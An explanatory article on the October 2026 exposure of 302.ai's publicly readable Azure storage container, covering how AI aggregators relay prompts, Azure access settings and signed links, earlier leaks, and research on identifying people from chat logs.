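# The 302.ai data exposure of October 2026

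## What 302.ai is and what was found in October 2026

302.ai is an online service that sells access to other companies' AI models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes, in a Microsoft Azure storage container that anyone on the internet could read. A storage container, or bucket, holds files in a cloud service and has its own access settings. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), pictures, video and sound took up most of the space, but the container also held more than 144,000 logs of conversations with AI models. Some of those came from the support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer that Cybernews did not name.

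Many of the people whose messages were in those logs had probably never heard of 302.ai. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot about a delivery sees only the shop's name, but the message can end up in a third company's storage because of the kind of service that businesses like 302.ai provide.

### What an AI aggregator sells

A company that wants models from several developers can open an account with each, but it then has to manage several contracts, bills and secret keys, and its programmers have to handle small differences in how each developer wants to receive requests. An AI aggregator provides access to all the models through one account. The customer tops up a single balance and sends every request to the aggregator, naming the model to use. GMI Cloud, which runs such a service, says in its customer contract that it acts "solely as a technical intermediary", handling billing, routing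 and accounts but not operating the models.

Most of this traffic goes through an API, the interface one program uses to send requests to another. 302.ai's *API Pricing* page describes its APIs as "basically aligned with official ones", so a programmer who has built something on OpenAI's API should be able to move it to 302.ai by changing little more than the address and the key.

Large institutions use aggregators for convenience, which is the legitimate reason to do so. According to *Pricing of AI Models*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the university gets OpenAI's models through Azure, the Gemini models from Google, and everything else through OpenRouter, another aggregator. The university bills its own users, so an aggregator's customer may itself be passing the service on to other people.

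The other reason is access. In *302,在你需要的时候带你中转到AI* (roughly, "302, a relay to AI when you need it"), the blogger eryajf recalls signing up with OpenAI early on through a website that receives verification texts for other people. The free credit on those first accounts was due to expire in April 2023. Worried about being cut off, eryajf bought two ready-made accounts, and OpenAI soon banned both. One person's story doesn't show how common this is, but it explains a good part of the demand. People whom a developer won't accept as customers can buy the same model from someone who has an account.

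### The path of one request

Suppose a furniture shop's programmer has connected the support chatbot on its website to Anthropic's model Claude through 302.ai. A buyer tells the chatbot that a table arrived broken and gives a name and address for the replacement.

1. The shop's server puts together a request. It contains the name of the model, the shop's instructions to the chatbot, the conversation so far and the buyer's new message, all as ordinary text in JSON, a common format for structured data. The text that goes to the model is the prompt. The server adds the secret key that 302.ai gave the shop and sends the whole thing to 302.ai over HTTPS, the same encryption that protects a visit to a bank's website.
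2. 302.ai's server decrypts the request, looks up the key, checks that the shop has money left and reads which model the shop wants.
3. The server writes a fresh request in the form that Anthropic expects, with 302.ai's own key in place of the shop's, encrypts it and sends it on.
4. Claude generates an answer, and Anthropic's server returns it to 302.ai. It cannot return it to the shop, because it has no connection to the shop.
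5. 302.ai's server decrypts the answer, works out the price, deducts it from the shop's balance and sends the answer, encrypted once more, to the chatbot on the shop's website.

302.ai has not described its internal systems, and it may buy access to some models from an intermediate supplier, in which case requests would pass through one more company. But any service that forwards and bills requests has to work roughly this way.

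The buyer's message travels through two encrypted connections, and between them it sits on 302.ai's server as readable text, including the name and address. According to *“中转站6TB”泄露* (2026), a September article about relays of this type on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the relay has to end the encrypted connection and read the JSON in order to forward, rewrite, bill and retry a request. HTTPS protects the message from eavesdroppers along the way, but not from the relay itself. Besides prompts and answers, the relay can see program code, error logs and the occasional password or database address that somebody pastes in by mistake.

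Messaging apps avoid this problem by encrypting each message so that only the final recipient can read it. The ordinary APIs that aggregators resell do not do this. A model developer could in principle offer such encryption, but the aggregator would then need another way to measure usage for billing and could no longer translate between developers' formats.

The five steps take seconds, and none of them requires 302.ai to keep the text. Once the shop has its answer, 302.ai could delete the text and keep only a record of the time, the model and the price. Pictures and videos are a bit different, since somebody has to store a generated video until the customer downloads it, which may partly explain why an aggregator would fill terabytes of cloud storage. Conversations don't need to be stored for later download, but a person or an automated process at 302.ai's end wrote them to the container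 anyway.

### 302.ai by its own account

The *302.AI Getting Started Guide*, last revised in June 2025, compares 302.ai to a supermarket that sells both ready meals and raw ingredients. The ready meals are the finished tools in its App Store, which people can use immediately in a browser to work with text, pictures, audio, video and code. There were 59 of these tools by May 2025. The raw ingredients are the APIs in its API Market, which programmers use to build their own products. 302.ai runs its finished tools on the same APIs that it sells, according to a *FAQ* on its pricing site.

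302.ai has no subscription. Customers pay in advance, with a minimum of $5 according to the *FAQ* in its help centre, and the company deducts each use from a balance that never expires. It charges for chat models by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Drawing tools and many others cost a fixed amount per call. The company estimated in its guide that light use would cost about $5 a month, compared with $20 to $30 for a subscription to an AI tool. It gave new users with a referral code $1 to try the service.

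302.ai markets itself to individuals, as its prices suggest, but it also calls itself an enterprise platform. It offers account managers, 24-hour support and open-source versions of its tools that companies can adapt. Cybernews's researchers, quoted by Tech Times UK, concluded from the files that "some companies used the service for enterprise tasks", and gave the sex doll manufacturer's chatbot as their example.

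302.ai is designed so that one customer can pay for many users, which makes it harder to estimate how many people the exposure affected. A manager sets up a chatbot or a tool, caps the daily spending and sends a link and a share code to colleagues, friends, customers or a school class (the company's own examples). Customers can also build 302.ai's models into their own websites, like the furniture shop above. A single account might therefore represent one person, thirty pupils or every visitor to an online shop. Even a full list of 302.ai's customers, which nobody outside the company has, would not show how many people's words passed through the service.

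The container that Cybernews found belonged to 302.ai, and its logs held users' prompts and the models' answers, which is hard to reconcile with 302.ai's promises about privacy. It told readers of the guide that each user's chat history "is only saved in the local browser", meaning on the user's own machine, and that there was no chance of anyone snooping on it. In both FAQs it claimed that information from its "robots" or "bots", the ready-made chatbots, stays local, with "no data retention on the server side". To show it could be trusted, it also said that Proxy302, an older product from the same team, had run for four years without a data leak.

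Both could be true, or could have been true at different times. The promise in the FAQs is about 302.ai's own chatbots, while the logs may have come from customers' software that used the API, which is quite possibly how the sex doll manufacturer's chatbot worked. The help-centre FAQ dates from September 2024, and the company may have changed its practice since. Or an optional feature, such as one that saves or exports conversations, may have put copies in the cloud at a customer's request. Nobody has shown which of these explanations is right, if any. Still, a customer who had read all three documents would probably have had little reason to expect 302.ai to hold a large store of conversations.

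It is also unclear who legally made those promises, because 302.ai's registered name, owners and home country have not been established. The *About Us* page for 302 AI Studio, one of its products, said only that the page was under construction and would explain "who we are". Some details suggest a Chinese team, or at least a Chinese market: the company quotes a price for using only "domestic models", it converts tokens into Chinese characters before English, and customers such as eryajf write about it in Chinese. But a firm could also serve Chinese speakers from Singapore or Hong Kong, and its location determines which country's data protection authority could question it. Its revenue and number of customers are also unclear.

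### The find and how the news travelled

A Cybernews research team that looks for data left open on the internet found the Azure container, identified 302.ai as its owner and contacted the company. The data then went offline. Cybernews published its findings on 21 October 2026. It was not certain why the container was open but thought it was probably an accident, and it found no evidence that anyone malicious had opened or downloaded the files.

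These facts establish the order of events, but only the post has a firm date. It is not known when the researchers first saw the files, when they wrote to 302.ai or when the container was closed. The closure came no later than 23 October, when Tech Times UK reported it, and very probably before the 21st, because security researchers normally delay publishing until the files are inaccessible, to avoid showing thieves where to look. The missing start date matters more, because seventeen million files left open for a day are a much smaller problem than the same files left open for a year, and the known facts don't show how long these were exposed. It is also unclear whether 302.ai reacted within hours or weeks. No public explanation from the company has come to light.

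The container's 17.6 million files totalled 22.72 terabytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per file, which is a plausible size for a picture but very large for a text conversation. Chat logs made up less than one per cent of the files, so both totals mostly reflect how many images, videos and recordings had accumulated, and they would be much the same without any conversations. The harm to a given person depends far more on what the chat logs contained.

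Nothing in the find suggests a leak at OpenAI or Anthropic. 302.ai gives its customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, and each chat log includes the name of the model that answered. A log with Claude's name in it is evidence that a request went to Claude, but not that anybody got into Anthropic's systems, because 302.ai had the prompt and the answer in readable form on its own servers and could make its own copy. The same logs would have been exposed even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had guarded their systems perfectly. Tech Times UK also makes this point. Similarly, a customer's open container in Azure does not show that anyone broke into Azure itself.

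The story spread over the following days. Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) appeared on the technology site TechRadar on 22 October, the Tech Times UK article followed on the 23rd, and Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) came out on the security site eSecurity Planet on the 26th. All three rely on the same investigation by Cybernews, so if two of them agree on a number, that shows only that their writers copied it correctly. No second team is known to have examined the container, and outsiders can no longer recount the files because the data is offline.

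TechRadar's headline has "over 18 million files", while the other two reports have 17.6 million. Rounding 17.6 to the nearest million gives 18, but not "over 18". Even counting the chat logs twice and adding the 26,000 or so ZIP archives that Cybernews also listed gives only about 17.8 million. Cybernews may have corrected its figure later, but both of the later articles have the lower number, and Tech Times UK pairs it with a size exact to two decimal places. The headline figure is most likely a careless rounding, and 17.6 million is the number to use.

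Other coverage was less precise. TechRadar wrote "open database" in its summary line, but Cybernews described a store of files. Tech Times UK was careful in the body of its article but wrote "millions of private AI user prompts" in a photo caption. Cybernews counted logs, and one log can hold a long conversation, so the caption's figure is possible. For example, 144,000 logs with fourteen prompts each would contain about two million prompts. But the findings that Tech Times UK relays don't include a count of prompts.

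## How cloud storage becomes readable by anyone

302.ai kept its files in Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's cloud service for storing files in bulk. A blob is a file of any kind. According to Microsoft's *Discover Azure Blob storage resource types*, a customer opens a storage account, creates containers in it and puts blobs into the containers. An account can hold any number of containers, and a container can hold any number of blobs, so a company can store 17.6 million files in one place without having to divide them.

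Each file has its own web address, made up of the names of the account, the container and the file. The address works from anywhere in the world, as Microsoft intends. Microsoft's *Explore Azure Blob storage* lists serving images to browsers, streaming video and audio, and writing log files among the service's purposes. Azure protects a file by checking whether the sender of each request has permission, but it skips this check if the container is open.

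### Access levels and the default

The owner of a container chooses one of three access levels, according to Microsoft Azure's *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs*. The level determines what someone without a password or key can do.

| Access level | Read a file at a known address | List the files in the container |
|---|---|---|
| Private | No | No |
| Blob | Yes | No |
| Container | Yes | Yes |

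The Blob level offers some protection if a service gives every picture a long random name. A stranger has practically no chance of guessing the name, so the address works like a password for that one picture. The address never expires and anyone who receives it can pass it on, but strangers can't browse the pictures. The Container level removes this protection because Azure gives anyone who asks a complete list of the names in that container, though strangers still can't list the account's other containers.

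In Azure, the owner sets one access level for a whole container and cannot set a different one for a single file. That level applies to every file in the container, including files added years later.

New containers are private, so a container becomes public only if someone changes its access level. Even then, if the storage account disallows anonymous access, none of its containers can be public. To make a container public in a new account, the owner has to allow anonymous access for the account and then change the container's access level.

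The second barrier is fairly recent. Microsoft's *Choose to allow or disallow blob public access on Azure Storage accounts* describes the older default, which let an account's owner make containers public without touching the switch. Microsoft reversed this default in September 2023 for accounts that customers create on its website, and in November for those they create with programs. It left existing accounts as they were, according to Chakraborti (2023), in *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts*. In an older account, changing one menu setting may still be enough to make a container public. 302.ai has not said when it opened its account.

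### Signed links

A company can also keep a container private and still let a customer download one picture from it by sending them a signed link, which Microsoft calls a shared access signature. The link is the file's web address followed by text that sets out what the holder may do (read, write, delete or list, for example), when the permission starts and ends, and how much of the storage it covers. The text ends with a signature, a code that the company's software computes from those terms and a secret key. If somebody changes the end date, the signature no longer matches and Azure refuses the request. An example in Microsoft's *Discover shared access signatures* gives read-only access to one medical image for eight hours.

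Azure doesn't check who is using such a link, so anyone who gets hold of it has the same rights as the person it was meant for. Its safety depends on how much access it gives and for how long. A link can cover a whole storage account, let its holder delete files and remain valid for decades.

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers put a link like that in a public GitHub repository so that people could download their image-recognition models. The link opened the entire storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* lists passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees among the contents. The link also gave full control of the account, so a stranger could have hidden malicious code in the models.

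Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023. According to its timeline, the link was due to stop working on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone extended it to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. By then, the account had been open to anyone with the link for almost three years.

During all that time, the account looked private to any administrator who inspected its settings, because a user's own computer creates this type of link and Azure keeps no record of it. Microsoft's scanner, which searched the company's public code for such links, detected this one, but the finding was marked as a false positive (Microsoft, 2023).

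Microsoft said that an employee had shared a link with too many permissions, that no customer data was exposed, and that neither Azure Storage nor the signed-link feature had a vulnerability. It recommended a lifetime of one hour or less for all signed links. Wiz argued that nobody should use account-wide links for outside sharing, because owners can't track them and can cancel one only by replacing the key that signed it, which also disables every other link signed with that key. Wiz has a commercial interest, since it sells software that looks for these links, but its argument is stronger because advice to make links carefully doesn't help an administrator who can't see which links exist.

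Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* recommends a safer type of link, which relies on a user's login credentials instead of the account key. Wiz notes that this type lasts seven days at most. Another safer option is a link that refers to a stored policy, which the owner can withdraw later without replacing the key. Account-wide links still don't support such policies. However, according to Microsoft Azure's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, owners can now limit how long new links can last.

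### Why a service that makes pictures opens its storage

A chatbot's text answer is usually short enough to fit in the reply to a request. A generated video is much larger, so the reply often contains only a web address from which the user's browser loads the video. Tech Times UK reports that 302.ai's container held nearly 9 terabytes of images, 7.7 of video and 5.6 of audio, which leaves roughly half a terabyte for everything else, including chat logs.

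The company can make that address work in several ways. It can pass each file through its own server, which has to carry all the traffic. It can issue signed links, which Microsoft describes as the typical method for browser and mobile applications, but if a customer puts a generated picture on a web page through a link that lasts an hour, the picture will stop loading when the link expires. Or it can make the container public, which keeps every address working indefinitely without any more code. This may be a reasonable choice if the container holds only pictures that customers mean to publish.

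Suppose a small firm sells generated pictures and also runs a chatbot. It has one container, called "results".

1. In January the container is private and holds 200,000 pictures with random names. The firm sends its customers signed links that last an hour.
2. In March customers complain that pictures are vanishing from their websites. A programmer changes the container's access level from Private to Container, and the pictures load again. The Blob level would have fixed the problem too, but on the customers' websites the two look exactly the same.
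3. In June a colleague wants to find out why the chatbot gives some bad answers, and sets the server to save every conversation. The server already has permission to write to "results", so the colleague puts the conversations there, in a folder called "logs".
4. By September the folder holds 5,000 conversations. A stranger who asks Azure for the list of files gets their names along with those of the pictures, and can open every one.

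The folder does not protect the files, because it is only part of each file's name and the access level is set on the container. If the programmer had chosen Blob in March, a stranger could not have listed the conversations but could still have opened any whose address had leaked or was easy to guess.

Neither employee decided to publish conversations, and neither saw an error message. The firm's ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem too, because it shows up only when someone tries to open a conversation without logging in. When a request includes credentials, Azure checks those and ignores the public setting, so software that always logs in works the same way before and after the change.

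The mistake can also happen in the opposite order, when someone opens a container for the pictures and the conversations are already in it. For this reason Microsoft advises customers to move containers that must be public into separate accounts reserved for them. Had the firm done this, it could have kept anonymous access switched off in the account with the conversations, and no change to the picture container would have affected them.

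### What may have happened at 302.ai

Cybernews supposed that the exposure was accidental, but only 302.ai could see why the files were readable. Outsiders can rarely confirm the cause, because Azure doesn't show them a container's permission settings, even when it lets them list and read everything in it.

Cybernews reported the number of files and the space each type of media took up, which is hard to work out without a list of the files and their sizes. The Blob level doesn't provide such a list, so the container was probably set to the Container level, or the researchers had found a signed link or a key that allowed listing. News reports called the storage "publicly accessible", which fits the first explanation better, though journalists also use the phrase loosely.

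If the access level was the cause, 302.ai may have made the container public so that customers could load their pictures. The mixture of media and chat logs in the container fits this explanation well. The links that 302.ai sent to customers would be good evidence. If they were plain addresses in this container, the company meant strangers to be able to read at least some of its contents. If they were signed, the company had no need to make the container public, and was more likely to have done so by mistake. Customers who kept their old links could check this without 302.ai's help.

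Someone might instead have opened the container for a short job, such as moving files to another system, and forgotten to close it. The date of the change would then matter most. A container that had been public since its first picture arrived was probably made public on purpose, but a change on an ordinary day years later would suggest a forgotten job. 302.ai could settle the point if it kept a record of changes to its settings.

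A signed link that covered too much, like Microsoft's, or a leaked account key, which opens everything in the storage account, would have exposed the data without changing the access level from Private. Azure can log requests that use signed links, including which key signed the link and what permissions it carried, but only if the owner has turned on logging for that account. The repair would also be evidence of the cause, because 302.ai could close a public container by changing its access level but would have had to replace the key to stop an account-wide link or a leaked key. An employee or an intruder could also have opened the storage on purpose, though nothing so far suggests that.

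A similar company did explain its mistake. In August 2024, Cybernews found 346,381 files that WotNot, an Indian firm that builds chatbots for other businesses, had left in a misconfigured Google Cloud container (Cluley, 2024, *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*). WotNot said that it had changed the container's access policy for a particular use and had not properly checked who could read the files afterwards, which is close to what the programmer did in March in the example. One company's account can't settle what 302.ai did, but it shows that this type of accident happens in this type of business. A similar accident is also the most plausible explanation for 302.ai's exposure, given that pictures and conversations shared a container.

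### How common open storage is

Nobody knows how many open containers there are. The best academic study, *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025), used an existing index of open storage at four cloud companies. In January 2024 the index listed 453,296 containers, including 316,180 on Amazon's cloud and 55,846 on Azure.

The count depends heavily on the index. Six months earlier, the index had listed 647,673 containers, including 100,702 on Azure, and the Azure figure then halved by late September 2023. Microsoft's new default can hardly explain the drop, because it applied only to new accounts and had barely begun. El Yadmani and colleagues point out that some owners close their containers between scans and the index removes entries on request. Many organisations also leave containers open deliberately to publish files.

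In a newer, larger count, the privacy company Mysterium VPN found 535,480 open containers, with 19.6 billion files, on five cloud platforms in data from March 2026. The count included an extra platform, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase since 2024 is real. Paganini (2026), in *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet*, explains that Mysterium VPN's researchers sorted the files by type and name. They reported 685,000 credential files and nearly a million database dumps. A file's name is weak evidence of its contents, and a company that sells privacy tools has a reason to present the problem as large, but Mysterium VPN acknowledged that most of the files were mundane.

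For comparison, the academic study examined 400 open containers from each cloud company. The ones on Azure held about 15,700 files on average, though the true average may be higher because the index stopped counting at around a million files per container. More than three quarters of the files were pictures in the two most common formats. 302.ai's container held more than a thousand times as many files as the Azure average.

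The researchers then searched the whole index for passwords and access keys in ten file types that programmers often use for code and settings. They found 215 in the 453,296 containers, which is a minimum because they counted only secrets that they could confirm were still valid without intruding on anyone's systems. The search did not measure how much personal data was exposed. The researchers left out PDF documents, for instance, because those were unlikely to contain passwords.

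The researchers reported 160 of the leaks to the owners and the rest to the cloud companies. Ninety-five were fixed. The researchers give the rate as 59 per cent, so they evidently counted only the 160 leaks whose owners they could identify. Twenty organisations replied. Some owners closed the container but never cancelled the password or key that had been in it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

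## What the files contained and what a chat log reveals

By size, almost everything in 302.ai's container was pictures, video and sound. Tech Times UK gives the media in terabytes and the conversations as numbers of files:

| Contents | Amount | Share of the container |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Nearly 9 TB | About 39% of the volume |
| Video | 7.7 TB | 34% of the volume |
| Audio | 5.6 TB | 25% of the volume |
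| Chat logs in JSON | More than 144,000 files | 0.8% of the files |
| ZIP archives of conversation data | More than 26,000 files | 0.15% of the files |
| Documents | Not reported | Unknown |

The media make up about 98 per cent of the 22.72 terabytes. If a typical chat log held 3,000 words, or about 20 kilobytes, all 144,000 logs would total roughly 3 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. A stranger who wanted only the conversations could have skipped nearly all the other data.

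The ZIP archives held conversation summaries, users' inputs, the models' outputs and attached files. Some of the documents were about research on developing language models, and others looked like material uploaded for private analysis. Attachments can be more revealing than the conversation around them. Someone who wants a contract summarized might type one line and upload the whole document, including both parties' names and addresses. Any text editor can open a JSON file, and a short program can search thousands of logs for anything that looks like a phone number.

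### Why the totals don't count people

Nobody has published the number of people affected, and it can't be worked out from the number of files or the amount of data. One customer who makes product videos can fill a terabyte, while questions from ten thousand shoppers fit in a fraction of a gigabyte.

The number of chat logs gives a better estimate of how many people were involved, but the range is still very wide. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users in the United States and four European countries, who averaged 461 conversations each. They also counted an average of 1.8 per user in WildChat, a research dataset from a chatbot service that tells users it will share their conversations. At the first rate, 144,000 conversations would come from about 310 people, and at the second, from 80,000. 302.ai probably had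 both kinds of user, since some of its customers work with it regularly, while a shopper may ask a support chatbot one question and never return.

Even this assumes that each log holds one whole conversation. But each request includes the conversation so far, so if 302.ai saved a log for every request, a ten-message chat could have produced ten overlapping logs. The ZIP archives may repeat the same conversations or contain different ones. People who never used any of these services can also appear in the logs, because users write about relatives and colleagues.

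The data in another recent leak did allow a count. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, an independent researcher who goes by Harry got access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes requests to other companies' models. Its database had files for individual users with their complete chat histories. The messages included requests for help with suicide, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). The fields Cybernews listed for 302.ai's logs include no user name or account number, though the "other metadata" it mentioned might contain one.

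### One support chat, field by field

Each of 302.ai's logs recorded the user's prompts, the model's answers, the model's name, timestamps and the cost in tokens. The buyer with the broken table, from the furniture shop example, might have left a log like this:

| Field | Contents of the invented log | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A report of a broken table leg, with an order number, an address, a phone number and a request to deliver after 6 pm because the house is empty until then | Where the buyer lives, what they bought and when nobody is home |
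| Answer | An apology and the promise of a new table on Friday evening | That a delivery is due |
| Model | A version of Claude | Nothing about the buyer, but one of the shop's suppliers |
| Timestamp | Tuesday 13 October 2026, 12:47 | When the buyer was online |
| Token cost | $0.004 | Roughly how long the exchange was |

The timestamp shows which date "Friday evening" refers to, so the last three fields are less harmless than they look. On that Friday, a fraudster could send the buyer a text that mentions the order number and the broken leg and asks for a small redelivery fee. The buyer would have good reason to believe it, because only the shop should know those details, though the same text would fool hardly anyone a year later.

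A competitor can also sort thousands of such logs by date to see how many complaints the shop gets each week and which products break. Adding up the costs in the logs shows how much the shop spends on its chatbot.

An unknown number of the real logs contained dates of birth, genders, contact details and home addresses, which the users had probably typed in themselves.

### The sex doll manufacturer's logs

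Cybernews found "multiple" logs from the support chatbot of a "prominent" sex doll manufacturer, which could mean five or five thousand. It did not establish that the container held all of the chatbot's conversations, let alone details of every customer. It is also not known whether any of the logs with home addresses came from this chatbot, though a reader who sees both facts in one news story could easily assume that some did.

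Fadilpašić called some of the exposed records "very embarrassing" in a headline. Even a routine conversation can embarrass someone. If the buyer's message about a late delivery had gone to this manufacturer instead of the furniture shop, with the same address and request for an evening slot, it would suggest that someone at that address had bought a sex doll.

Even if the purchase was legal and made together with a partner, most people would want to decide for themselves who knows about it. A blackmailer would need only the address and the name of the shop to threaten to tell the person's family or employer. The conclusion may also be wrong, for example if a housemate placed the order, but the person can correct it only by discussing the matter with whoever heard the rumour. EU law gives extra protection to data about a person's sex life partly for such reasons.

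Cybernews recognised whose chatbot it was, so something in the files must have identified the manufacturer, even if the customer never typed its name. That information was most likely in the chatbot's instructions, which normally name the company and are sent with every request, or in the model's answers. With a clinic's or debt adviser's chatbot, knowing who received even an ordinary question like "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" can suggest that the person is seeking medical care or help with debt.

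### Identifying someone without a name

Leaving a name out of a chat helps against someone who searches the files for a particular person, but much less against someone who starts with an interesting conversation and wants to know who wrote it. Many people expect that leaving out their name will protect them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, a 2026 study of how people decide what to tell a chatbot, a student copied an insurance document from just below the name and explained, "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine."

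An address or phone number often identifies the person immediately. A date of birth works nearly as well if the reader also knows the person's gender and town. Eighty years contain about 29,000 dates, or 58,000 combinations of date and gender, so in a town of 50,000, a resident shares their combination with fewer than one other person on average.

Vaguer details can also identify a person when combined. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an AI agent that compared 1,916 anonymised ChatGPT sessions with public sources. In one case, a rough location and an affiliation gave it a broad set of candidates. The person's role and research topics narrowed the search to a specific group or field, and hints about publications reduced it to a few people. Events mentioned in the chats then matched one person's public career history. The agent was right, but this is a single success, and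 the researchers could confirm it only because the logs came from their own group, which had at most twelve possible users.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the method works beyond a single lucky case. In the paper's system, a language model picks out identifying details from a person's writing, the system searches for people with similar details, and a model compares the best candidates. An agent with internet access identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI conducted interviews, with few false matches. The same work would take a dedicated human investigator hours, and the time required used to protect people whom nobody had a special reason to look for.

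These methods can learn little from one question about a table leg. They become more useful if someone can link a person's conversations. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) presents a test built on real prompts. Its researchers grouped WildChat conversations by user, using a scrambled version of the internet address together with the browser's type and language settings. If the unlisted metadata in 302.ai's logs included anything similar, a user who gave a name in one conversation would have attached it to all the others. The researchers left out prompts in languages other than English because these were so rare that the language alone would have identified their writers.

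A reader can also infer things the user never stated. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed messages in which 1,057 ChatGPT users described themselves, then used Llama 3.3, a freely available model, to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false positives. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For the typical user, the first 5% of the chat history was enough to infer country and gender.

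The errors followed a pattern. The model identified only half of the women, largely because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it placed nobody over 45 in the right age bracket. A stranger who profiles people from leaked logs this way will therefore expose some people and misjudge others. The chat histories had a median of more than 400 messages, so a short support chat would reveal much less.

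### How much people tell chatbots

The personal details in 302.ai's logs are not unusual. Karnam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label their volunteers' messages and found personal data in 35 per cent of conversations and 22 per cent of individual exchanges. Locations, family and friends, health and business projects came up most often. The rate was above half for job searches and for drafting emails. In 2023, 60 to 70 per cent of the participants revealed something personal in a given month, and the share later passed 90 per cent.

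Those participants were heavy users, since the researchers accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Human annotators checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels for personal data and found them only 79 per cent accurate, so the percentages are approximate.

Zaman and Garimella found a higher rate among paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, with personal information in 34.5 per cent of 1.24 million messages. Of the messages with personal information, a quarter were about jobs and education, 1.7 per cent were about sex or dating, and 1.9 per cent involved account credentials. The credentials category comes to about 8,000 messages, or one in every 155 that the volunteers sent.

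Labelling may explain part of the difference. Zaman and Garimella told the model sorting the messages to assume that whatever users asked about concerned themselves, unless they clearly indicated otherwise, so a nursing student's exam question about diabetes could count as a disclosure of illness. Karnam and colleagues instead used the definitions in EU data protection law.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a second analysis of the same volunteers, focused on health. It found personal health data in 21 per cent of 179,057 conversations, though it counted diet, exercise and sleep as well as illness. It found high or extreme privacy risks, from details such as stigmatised conditions and precise locations, in 3.6 per cent.

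They also examined the notes that ChatGPT saves about its users for later conversations. ChatGPT had written more than 95 per cent of these without being asked, and some recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. The conversation summaries in 302.ai's ZIP archives could have a similar flaw. A summary might describe somebody who once asked about a racing heart as a heart patient, and a stranger who read only the summary could not detect the error.

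*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that earlier research on public collections of chats also found email addresses and passport numbers. Even participants who considered themselves careful about privacy often revealed sensitive information indirectly.

The 35 per cent figure comes from volunteers talking to ChatGPT as individuals, so it doesn't support an estimate that 50,000 of 302.ai's logs held personal data. A company that translates product descriptions through 302.ai's API could produce thousands of logs without personal details, while a support chatbot routinely asks for an order number or an address. The studies are a better guide to what kinds of information such logs contain than to how many of 302.ai's logs contained them.

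### Is a leaked conversation worse than a leaked password?

A leaked conversation is worse than a leaked password when it reveals facts a person can't change, such as a date of birth, an illness or a past purchase. A user can change a password in a minute, which makes the leaked copy useless.

It fails as a general rule because a stolen password can do a lot of damage before its owner changes it. The thief may empty an account or copy years of private messages, and changing the password undoes neither. The owner also has to act, and some of the owners in El Yadmani and colleagues' study never did.

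A login can also give access to a user's conversations. In 2025 Cybernews found an open server with 116 gigabytes of logs from three apps by Vyro AI, a Pakistani developer. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025) reports that the logs contained users' prompts and authentication tokens, which are codes that keep a user logged in and work much like passwords while valid. The server held only two to seven days of logs, but Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* notes that anyone with a valid token could have opened the user's chat history. If so, the tokens were arguably the most dangerous part of the leak, because they could have exposed months of older conversations.

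Many conversations, however, lose their value quickly or never had any. The buyer's Friday delivery is useless to a fraudster by the following week, and most of the exchanges that Karnam and colleagues examined contained no personal data. Some conversations contain passwords, as Zaman and Garimella's volunteers showed, so one log can cause both kinds of harm. Its owner can change the password, but can only guard against misuse of the other details by being suspicious of callers who know too much. A shopper who has never heard of 302.ai has no particular reason to be suspicious.

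## Exposed, accessed or stolen

News reports about open storage often confuse three claims. Data is exposed if people who have no right to read it could do so, whether or not anyone did. It is accessed if at least one such person opened or listed the files, even if that person was a well-meaning researcher. It is stolen if someone copied the files to keep, use, sell or publish them.

Exposure is easier to prove than access or theft. While the files are open, anyone can prove it by downloading one without a password. Once the owner closes the storage container, outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust whoever ran it before then.

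An entry in the owner's records can prove that someone accessed data, and so can an outsider's description of what the files contain. Cybernews reported which fields 302.ai's chat logs had and what personal details people had typed into them, which shows that researchers accessed the exposed data.

Theft is harder to prove because a download record shows where a file went but not why the person downloaded it. The usual proof is a copy that turns up somewhere else, but its source can still be uncertain. If the furniture shop's buyer got a text about the broken table leg and a redelivery fee, the sender might have found the details in 302.ai's container, in the shop's email or at the courier's. A planted secret, meaning a fake password or link placed in a single prompt, removes most of this doubt. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*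 that strangers used some of the secrets planted by researchers at the security company Dragos.

Nothing of this kind has surfaced for 302.ai, where Cybernews reported no evidence of malicious access.

### What "no evidence of malicious access" is worth

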